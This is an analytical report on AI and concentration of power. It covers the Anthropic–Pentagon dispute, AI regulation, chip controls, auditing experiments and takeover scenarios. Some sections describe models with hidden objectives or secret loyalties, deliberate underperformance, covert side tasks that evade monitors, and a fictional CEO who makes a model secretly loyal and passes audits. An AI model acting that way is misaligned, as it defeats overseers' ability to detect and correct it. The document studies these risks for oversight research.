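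Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department of War move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the concerns understandable but said that none of his other suppliers would ever hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception.

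Both positions make sense even if neither side planned to entrench control. A military has good reason not to depend on a supplier's permission during an operation, and a supplier has good reason not to sell a product for work it considers unsafe. But Anthropic's terms would have let a private company decide something that voters normally leave to elected officials, while the department's would have left the limits to the law as the government itself interpreted it.

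In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that American agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers. He says that if they bought enough of it and analysed it with AI, they could in effect carry out mass surveillance without breaking any law.

### From ultimatum to exclusion

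On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply goods essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to national security.

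Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department issued formal designations under two laws on 3 March and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Eight other agencies ordered an end to its use, most within hours of the president's post.

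OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War at about the same time. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but relied more on technical limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the department can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems and can update them. After critics objected that the deal might still allow mass surveillance, OpenAI negotiated additions. Notebookcheck reports that one requires a separate agreement before defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA can use the service.

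OpenAI seems to have kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. The district court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it. This difference weakens the department's claim that it was worried about a supplier interfering with its software, because OpenAI's safety systems could in principle block a request in the middle of an operation. The claim could still be true, since the department may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted its contract.

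### Two courts, two answers

Because the department had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
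| Anthropic's hold over Claude | None after delivery | Restrictions it trains into the model beforehand |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied partly on officials' conduct at the time. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, but on 4 March he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials were also discussing how to use Claude Mythos. She ruled that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business, though the department remained free to choose another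 supplier.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court was interpreting a broader law. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a supplier "manipulates" a product if it trains it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the supplier's motive. The judges in the majority saw no retaliation, because the department had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and excluded the company only after it turned down a contract term. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the judges' concern that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

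The two accounts of Anthropic's technical control are compatible, because a developer may be unable to access or change a model after delivery and still have decided, months earlier, what it will refuse to do. The appeals court's concern is the same one people have about secret loyalties, although Anthropic stated its restrictions openly in its contract. Two courts looked at largely the same events but drew opposite conclusions about why the government acted, so it would be rash to infer the government's intentions from the effect on Anthropic.

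Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. The National Law Review adds that, on the majority's reasoning, the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. A government that wanted to remove restraints on its use of AI could use that power against suppliers one at a time, whether or not this government had that aim.

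The case is still open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argued that the department had made its decision first and found reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

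The courts' speed is relevant to the response window. The government announced its bans in one afternoon. Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's ban and the designation before her within about a month, and gave her final ruling after six months. But the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, so the department could keep removing Claude while the judges considered whether the removal was legal.

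### What each side kept

Anthropic lost most of its defence business but kept its two restrictions, which it could evidently afford to do. A company with fewer customers might have given in long before any court ruled. Anthropic told the district court that the bans, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It still listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they closed the first day at $97.17, above the offer price of $83. Michael said on television the next morning that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

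The department gained a legal tool against suppliers but no control over Claude. It also could not do without Anthropic immediately. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. The full court, Congress or a later secretary of war can undo the exclusion without facing unbearable consequences.

The department couldn't change Anthropic's terms without the company's agreement, as Forethought would expect, but it got the terms it wanted from another supplier. One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard when others will sell a comparable system without the same limits. The safeguard would be much stronger if every frontier developer insisted on those limits, and employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic. But a group of companies able to dictate terms to an elected government would itself be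 a concentration of power.

### Who gets to make the rules

Most of the bodies that might restrain AI developers are still being designed, with the developers' help. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns, but doesn't require outside audits.

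Critics call such bargains regulatory capture, meaning that an industry comes to control its regulators. Supporters reply that governments know too little about frontier models to oversee them without the developers' help. The two California bills fit both views. The bill that most of the industry opposed produced no oversight, and the one that a developer backed became law without its strongest provision. These cases don't show whether a tougher bill would have passed if the companies had stayed silent.

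The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. The order doesn't override any state law, which only Congress or the courts can do, and a later president could withdraw it.

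A reasonable argument for a single national rule is that companies selling software in every state would not have to follow up to fifty sets of requirements, which would be hardest for small companies. But the effect on oversight depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal regulator with real powers could do more than any state, while overriding the state laws without replacing them would leave developers accountable mainly to themselves.

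AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose state-by-state AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such spending is legal and normal in American politics, and candidates often win or lose for other reasons. These donations show that the industry is divided, but legislators who hear mostly from AI companies on both sides may still neglect everyone else.

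### Paying the auditor

Two California bills address who would check AI developers' work. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify that developers were managing their risks. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, giving them a reason to submit to scrutiny. AB 1405 aims to make AI auditors trustworthy and would create a public register of them and a way to report their misconduct.

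Private certifiers can pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, which is a great advantage, but they depend on their customers. If one certifier approves nine applicants in ten and another approves six, developers will choose the first unless its certificate is worth less in court. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued risky securities also paid the agencies to rate them. The state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to developers, or by collecting a fee from all developers and paying the auditors itself.

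Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers. Such a law restrains a developer only if auditors have enough access to find problems and some official has the power and the will to act on their findings.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force.

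Anthropic signed the accord four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Its signature is poor evidence of pressure, because it may have wanted to please the government but had also argued for outside scrutiny of AI for years. The accord gives the companies a chance to shape the standards outsiders will use to judge them, and it gives the president a closer view of their work. Neither side has yet entrenched control, since any of the companies could drop its commitments at any time with little consequence except to its reputation.

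Its greater weakness is that nobody involved is independent of both the companies and the president. The head of the force may well restrain a reckless company, but the president can fire him at will, so he is badly placed to restrain a president who wants AI systems that obey him personally. Legislators, courts and state governments could do that, but the federal government has spent two years trying to reduce the states' role.

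Developers' support for a new body is weak evidence of whether they have captured it. Stronger evidence would be a decision that a supporter disliked but obeyed, such as a delayed release or a published finding that embarrassed it. If years pass without such a decision, either the developers have behaved very well or the body cannot make them do anything they don't already want to do, and outsiders will need access to its records to tell which. Decisions of this kind would also help to judge OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

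### Chips as an instrument of the state

A government can restrain a foreign developer only by controlling something the developer needs. The United States has tried to do this with chips. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It has since changed the policy several times.

| Date | American measure | Effect on Chinese buyers |
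|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slightly slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announced a licensing system for most of the world, then withdrew it in May | None, because it never took effect |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 if Nvidia paid 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
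| December 2025 | Agreed to allow the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent | Looser |

These controls are legally easy to reverse because the executive can tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress. The government says their purpose is to keep a military rival from getting technology that would strengthen its armed forces. That explains the restrictions even if the government has no wish to dominate AI. It is a weaker explanation for the later permissions, which some officials defended by arguing that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The payments also created a conflict of interest, because they gave the government a share in the sales it was supposed to police.

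China responded partly by refusing to buy, so threatening to cut off its supplies would have little effect. In 2025 Chinese officials questioned whether Nvidia's H20 chip contained hidden ways to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged companies from ordering it. In August 2026 Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from Chinese data centres in its sales forecast. China's leaders may have feared hidden functions, wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, or both.

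China can also withhold supplies. It refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. It began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025 and announced much wider controls in October, then suspended the wider controls weeks later in a truce with the United States. Each country can therefore hurt the other's industry, which discourages a complete cut-off but gives both a reason to build replacements for what the other supplies.

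If American chip controls keep changing, they may have the opposite of their intended effect. The United States cannot credibly commit to allowing sales, because this president or the next might withdraw permission. Chinese companies therefore have good reason to invest in their own chips even when American terms are generous, and later changes to American rules will not remove the factories they build. American exporters would lose a market they may never recover, and the government would lose leverage that it would want most if AI progress suddenly accelerated.

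So far the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without stopping them, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026. It is hard to say whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI by months or years, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips. The controls could matter more later, since a delay of a few months would put a Chinese company much further behind during an intelligence explosion.

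The United States and China have begun to talk about this kind of danger. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with another exchange due by November. China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither government agreed to limit its chips, data centres or research.

An incident channel could still prevent mistaken retaliation. If a training run fails or AI agents break into a foreign network, the victim has to guess whether the other government was responsible. A quick and believable explanation would help, but the other government would have to know what its own companies' systems had done. That knowledge depends on domestic oversight, which the United States is still debating.

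## Experiments on hidden loyalties, persuasion and refusal

A government can explain what its companies' AI systems did only if someone can identify those systems' objectives. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which investigators look for an objective that others have hidden in a model. Other experiments measure how well AI persuades people and how often it refuses to help someone take power.

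### Finding a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored its answers. The teams did not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. With so few teams, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 per cent, and a team that has learned the objective cannot repeat the exercise. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, sending prompts and reading the replies was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

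Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which they can run as often as they like. Their benchmark contains 56 research models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. The behaviours range from flattery to a secret loyalty, which appears as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, makes 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ends with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

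| What the investigator could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

More tools did not always help. The changes meant to encourage honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. Tools that examine a model's internals improved results on some models but never matched the best prompt-based tools.

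Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation, and nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble.

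Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate implies. If every attempt had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, three attempts would find the behaviour 73 per cent of the time. But the chance of success varies widely with the behaviour and the method. In one group of models, ordinary conversation revealed a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. At that rate, three attempts would find it about 18 per cent of the time. Two of the other tools found it in 15 of 16 attempts. An oversight body would therefore do better to hire auditors who use different methods than to pay for the same audit three times.

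Every model in the benchmark has something to find, but most of the models a regulator audits would probably be honest. Suppose one model in a hundred has a secret loyalty, and an audit flags 60 per cent of the disloyal models and 10 per cent of the honest ones. Only about 6 per cent of the flagged models would be disloyal, and a developer with something to hide could dismiss a true finding as another false alarm.

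### Auditors with less access or weaker AI

These results seem encouraging for outsiders, because the most successful tools didn't need access to a model's internals. But they did need controls that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, such as making the model continue a raw piece of text, and a developer can withhold those controls. A regulator without access to the internals could still ask for the right to query the model in unusual ways and very many times, which a developer could grant without handing over the model.

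That right might not be enough to find a narrow loyalty, one that affects a model's behaviour only in specific circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested auditors on small models with such loyalties. Auditors who worked only through prompts, with a realistic amount of help, couldn't tell these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. If a loyalty shows itself in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it at all.

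An auditor with weaker AI than the developer would be worse off still. The investigator in the benchmark was newer than the models it examined, most of which were based on Meta's Llama 3.3. A regulator auditing the leading developer would probably have to examine models more advanced than its own, and these experiments don't measure how quickly detection gets worse as that gap widens. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without being detected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

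A May 2026 research agenda on secret loyalties listed several open questions. It was unclear whether anyone could build a model with a broad loyalty, which would judge for itself when its beneficiary's interests were at stake and what to do about it. Such a model would be much more useful to someone seeking lasting control than one that responds to a single cue. Nobody had systematically tested existing detection methods on secret loyalties, or shown how to remove a loyalty without knowing what activates it.

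It may also be hard to distinguish loyalty to a person from knowledge about that person. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which xAI said was unintended. Auditors can compare a model's answers to questions that differ only in who benefits, such as requests for advice on the same merger with different buyers named. This would show whether the model favours one buyer, but not whether anyone intended it to.

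### Changing people's minds

An actor who can't deceive an oversight body's auditors might try to persuade its members, or the voters who choose them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 people, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings, compared with a neutral chat.

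| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

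The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Limiting its speed and length might therefore remove the advantage within a single conversation, but one system could still hold millions of conversations at once.

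False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made more false claims. This is a particular problem for officials who rely on AI advisers, because they may not notice when the advice becomes less accurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat. AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

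Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Suppose a campaign gets 5 per cent of voters to talk to its AI, and each point on the scale corresponds to one in a hundred of those voters switching sides. Roughly calculated, conversations on the eve of the vote would widen the margin by about 1.3 percentage points, which could decide a close election, but conversations held several months earlier would widen it by only 0.2. Getting millions of voters to spend a quarter of an hour arguing by text would probably be harder than supplying the AI, since the participants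 in these experiments had signed up to take part.

Officials differ even more from the people in the experiments. A regulator deciding whether to block a merger has colleagues and legal duties, has a reputation to protect, and hears from the merger's opponents. Participants heard from only one persuader, usually a stranger, and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But an AI adviser that an official consults every day would have many more chances to persuade than a stranger in one conversation, and nobody has tested how much difference that makes.

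Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that suppliers could gain power even if every campaign had the same AI, because a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. Campaigns might then be evenly matched on every issue except those that affected the supplier.

### Refusing to help

Developers' published rules address some of these dangers directly. Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation, according to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026). To apply Anthropic's rule, a model has to decide what counts as legitimate. Forethought recommends some rules that are easier to test. It wants AI systems to follow the law, and systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties. It also wants developers to write rules against helping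 with coups into their contracts with governments.

Whether models follow such rules depends on how people ask. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. But when asked for a routine change to software with an obviously authoritarian purpose, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ratings.

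Someone building a system of political control would need thousands of such small repairs, so models that refuse only explicit requests would hardly slow the project down. But models that questioned every database would be useless for ordinary government work. Hall acknowledges the objection that private companies should not decide which requests an elected government may make. The Pentagon made the same complaint about Anthropic.

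When Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, *Free Systems trains Claude directly* reported that Anthropic now uses the test, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", to train its models as well as to evaluate them. Training on the test could make models safer, but it makes later scores harder to interpret, since a model may have learned the scenarios rather than the principle behind them. Keeping some scenarios secret from developers would help to show which it had learned.

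Martorell and colleagues sent 24 models milder requests, none of which mentioned illegal or harmful means. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent from users who wanted to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 per cent from users who wanted to take that power for themselves. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. A higher refusal rate isn't always better, because people can have good reasons for wanting power, such as winning an election.

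A person seeking help also needs only one willing model. In this test, the strictest model refused about 35 per cent of the requests that would shift power, and the most permissive refused 1 per cent. These figures come from single answers by models that had not reasoned at length first, so a persistent user might get more help than the figures suggest.

Refusal can also protect people who have already entrenched themselves. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 versions of AI models with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused about three-quarters of the time. In more than half of those refusals, the model had considered reasons the rule might not deserve obedience and refused anyway. A government that had captured its courts could make opposition illegal, and AI trained mainly to respect rules would then be more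 useful to the government than to its opponents.

We learn little about insiders from these tests. Anthropic notes that "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, exist during training, so an executive with access to one would have little need to disguise a request. The company also found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. That could help an impostor or an official exceeding his authority. *Free Systems trains Claude directly* argues that the head of a frontier laboratory or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and that restraining such people requires rules outside the model.

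### Attempts that meet resistance

No experiment has tested a whole attempt to entrench control against people trying to stop it. Even tests of a single long operation are rare and hard to interpret. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign on its own. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

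The existing experiments also leave out most of what plotters and their opponents would do to each other. A developer with something to hide could delay an auditor or replace a suspect model before the audit. The auditor could respond by asking a court to order the evidence preserved, and a rival campaign could warn voters about the AI they were talking to. Researchers can't ethically try to seize a real institution, and a simulated one would lack much of what determines the outcome, such as whether frightened officials would obey an order they thought was illegal.

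## Scenarios, exercises and expert judgement

Researchers also write scenarios about attempts at entrenchment, or ask people to act them out. Two of the written scenarios each follow a fictional company that gains lasting control over AI in the United States, one in about a year and a half and the other in six years.

### The chief executive who acts first

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is set at OpenBrain, a company three to six months ahead of its American rivals. Kastner (2025) wrote it with the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed forecasts of AI.

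In one scenario, AI does most of OpenBrain's software research by July 2027. The chief executive expects the government to take over the company, or regulate it out of existence, once officials understand what it has. He has private use of a version of the AI that refuses nothing and keeps no record of their conversations. In August he uses it to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him. He gets the access it needs by telling a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies.

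Later that year the president puts OpenBrain under a committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive loses his special access and has to share decisions, but the committee takes advice from a model that already serves him. In early 2028 the committee and the model persuade the government to merge all American AI development into one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the rival companies demand an audit. The government agrees, but by then the model is too capable for their tools, so it passes. The army and much of the economy come to depend on it, and a politician close to the chief executive wins the presidency. Elected officials stay in office, but the chief executive makes the decisions.

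His preparation takes about a month. He collects administrative permissions and benefits from weak internal security, which the company never fixed because it didn't want to slow research. The sudden gain is the automation of research, which lets one man do what would once have required a team of engineers, any of whom might have reported him. The last good chance to stop him comes in August, when the employees could refuse his request or insist on a second person's approval. The government acts within months, which is fast for a government but still too late.

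The story depends most on two assumptions, that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they want and that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension. If the first is false, the chief executive may be putting in power an AI that will later turn on him, and he can't tell until it does. If the second is false, the auditors catch him. The mixed results of Sheshadri and colleagues' audits don't settle whether the second is true, and the audits examined models far weaker than OpenBrain's.

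A reader of Kastner's scenario on the forum LessWrong objected that it is hard to shift the balance of power massively without the losers noticing that something is wrong. Kastner replied that he had imagined an AI with superhuman political skill. Such skill goes well beyond anything researchers have measured, including the mostly short-lived effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

### The company that becomes indispensable

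In 80,000 Hours' scenario, a company called Apex AI moves more slowly. In 2029 its AI becomes able to do research as well as human scientists, and competitors, some of them Chinese, reach the same point within months. The American government fears China's industrial strength, so it puts all the country's AI development under an oversight council that works in secret. Apex gets seats on the council, supplies its systems and then wins a disputed merger.

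By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger with a developer called Paradox hear that it serves the national interest. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models. By 2035, the two companies' systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and control what council members see. The executives could openly seize the council but do not need to.

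In this scenario, the sudden gain comes first. In 2029, the seats and supply arrangements look like a modest benefit of Apex's lead. They become decisive only as the council's power grows, which gives opponents about three years to act. Their best chance is at the start, when the government could buy its security systems and advice from different companies. The merger gives them a worse chance, because the president still has the authority to block it but has to rely on Apex's forecasts to judge it.

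The scenario depends most on the assumption that nobody outside the council has AI good enough to notice the bias. This fits badly with the beginning of the story, where competitors are only months behind. A Chinese developer with a comparable model would have a strong reason to expose Apex. The American economy also triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. Counted from 2029, that is growth of about 20 per cent a year, and the story doesn't explain why China's own intelligence explosion does so little for its economy. 80,000 Hours calls the scenario "very stylised", so these gaps are more a reason to revise the story than to dismiss the danger.

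| | OpenBrain | Apex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early preparation | Permissions and private use of an AI, over about a month | Council seats and supply of its systems, from 2029 |
| Sudden gain | AI takes over most software research in 2027 | AI matches human researchers in 2029 |
| Last good chance to act | Employees refuse access in August 2027 | Government chooses separate suppliers in 2029 |
| Assumption that carries most weight | Loyalties are easy to instil and hard to detect | No outsider has AI good enough to detect bias |

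In both stories, the government responds to the danger by putting the developers under one body, which removes the outsiders best able to check the leader. This risk is useful to know about before a crisis, but the stories are not independent evidence for it. Kastner draws heavily on Forethought's report on coups and thanks Davidson and Hadshar for their feedback, and 80,000 Hours describes much the same mechanisms.

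### When people play the parts

An author can make every character choose whatever the plot requires. In a tabletop exercise the players choose for themselves, within the organisers' rules.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing senior members of the US National Security Council, and face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss it, get more news, usually bad, in a second turn, and recommend a course of action to the president. Note-takers record which questions divided the players and which powers they wished they had. In October 2025 Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours.

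The scenario closest to a contest over AI is Two Moonshots. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times and describe it in a companion report also called *Infinite Potential*. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks the government for help. Players who believed that the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

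Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. Capital, energy and data of this kind are scarce, and a company seeking lasting control would otherwise have to collect them years in advance. A frightened government might offer to help an opportunist who had not prepared. Permits and power stations would take much longer to arrange in reality than in a two-hour game, but the players' recommendations suggest that officials in a race would pay little attention to what the winner might do at home.

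The players were also not representative of the people who would make the decisions. Smith and colleagues list the participants in four sessions of a different scenario, in which AI agents escape human control. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former government officials. One 12-player session included only one official.

Newer exercises have included more of the people who would have to respond, though they deal more with attacks that use AI than with control over it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used RAND's method with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS, members of two congressional committees played the American side against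 an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations.

Rivals play a larger part in Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules of its first tabletop version. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a fixed technology tree. All teams commit before learning what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

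The game's three lead facilitators looked back on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In the 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they describe twelve patterns, several of which bear on entrenchment:

- Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there were several winners.
- Companies usually sided with their own country, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
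- Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- Governments were slow and mostly reacted to events.
- Cooperation usually required a government to impose it, and deception was common even after an agreement.

Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. The military attacks resemble what Fearon and Powell's models predict when a declining side sees its last chance to act. The joint victories count against the idea that one side will win alone.

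Both findings depend on the game's design, though. A team with two policy actions a turn will look slow whoever plays it, and a shared technology tree makes it easier for several teams to finish together. The patterns are also the facilitators' recollections. An outside specialist drew these out in a structured way, but they are described in words like "often" and "generally", so we don't know how many of the 43 games ended in war. Running the game also made the facilitators more worried about a military conflict over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

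### Sudden seizure or slow accumulation

Hadshar doubts that lasting control needs a coup. In a scenario she described to Qureshi, Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best state handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public believes.

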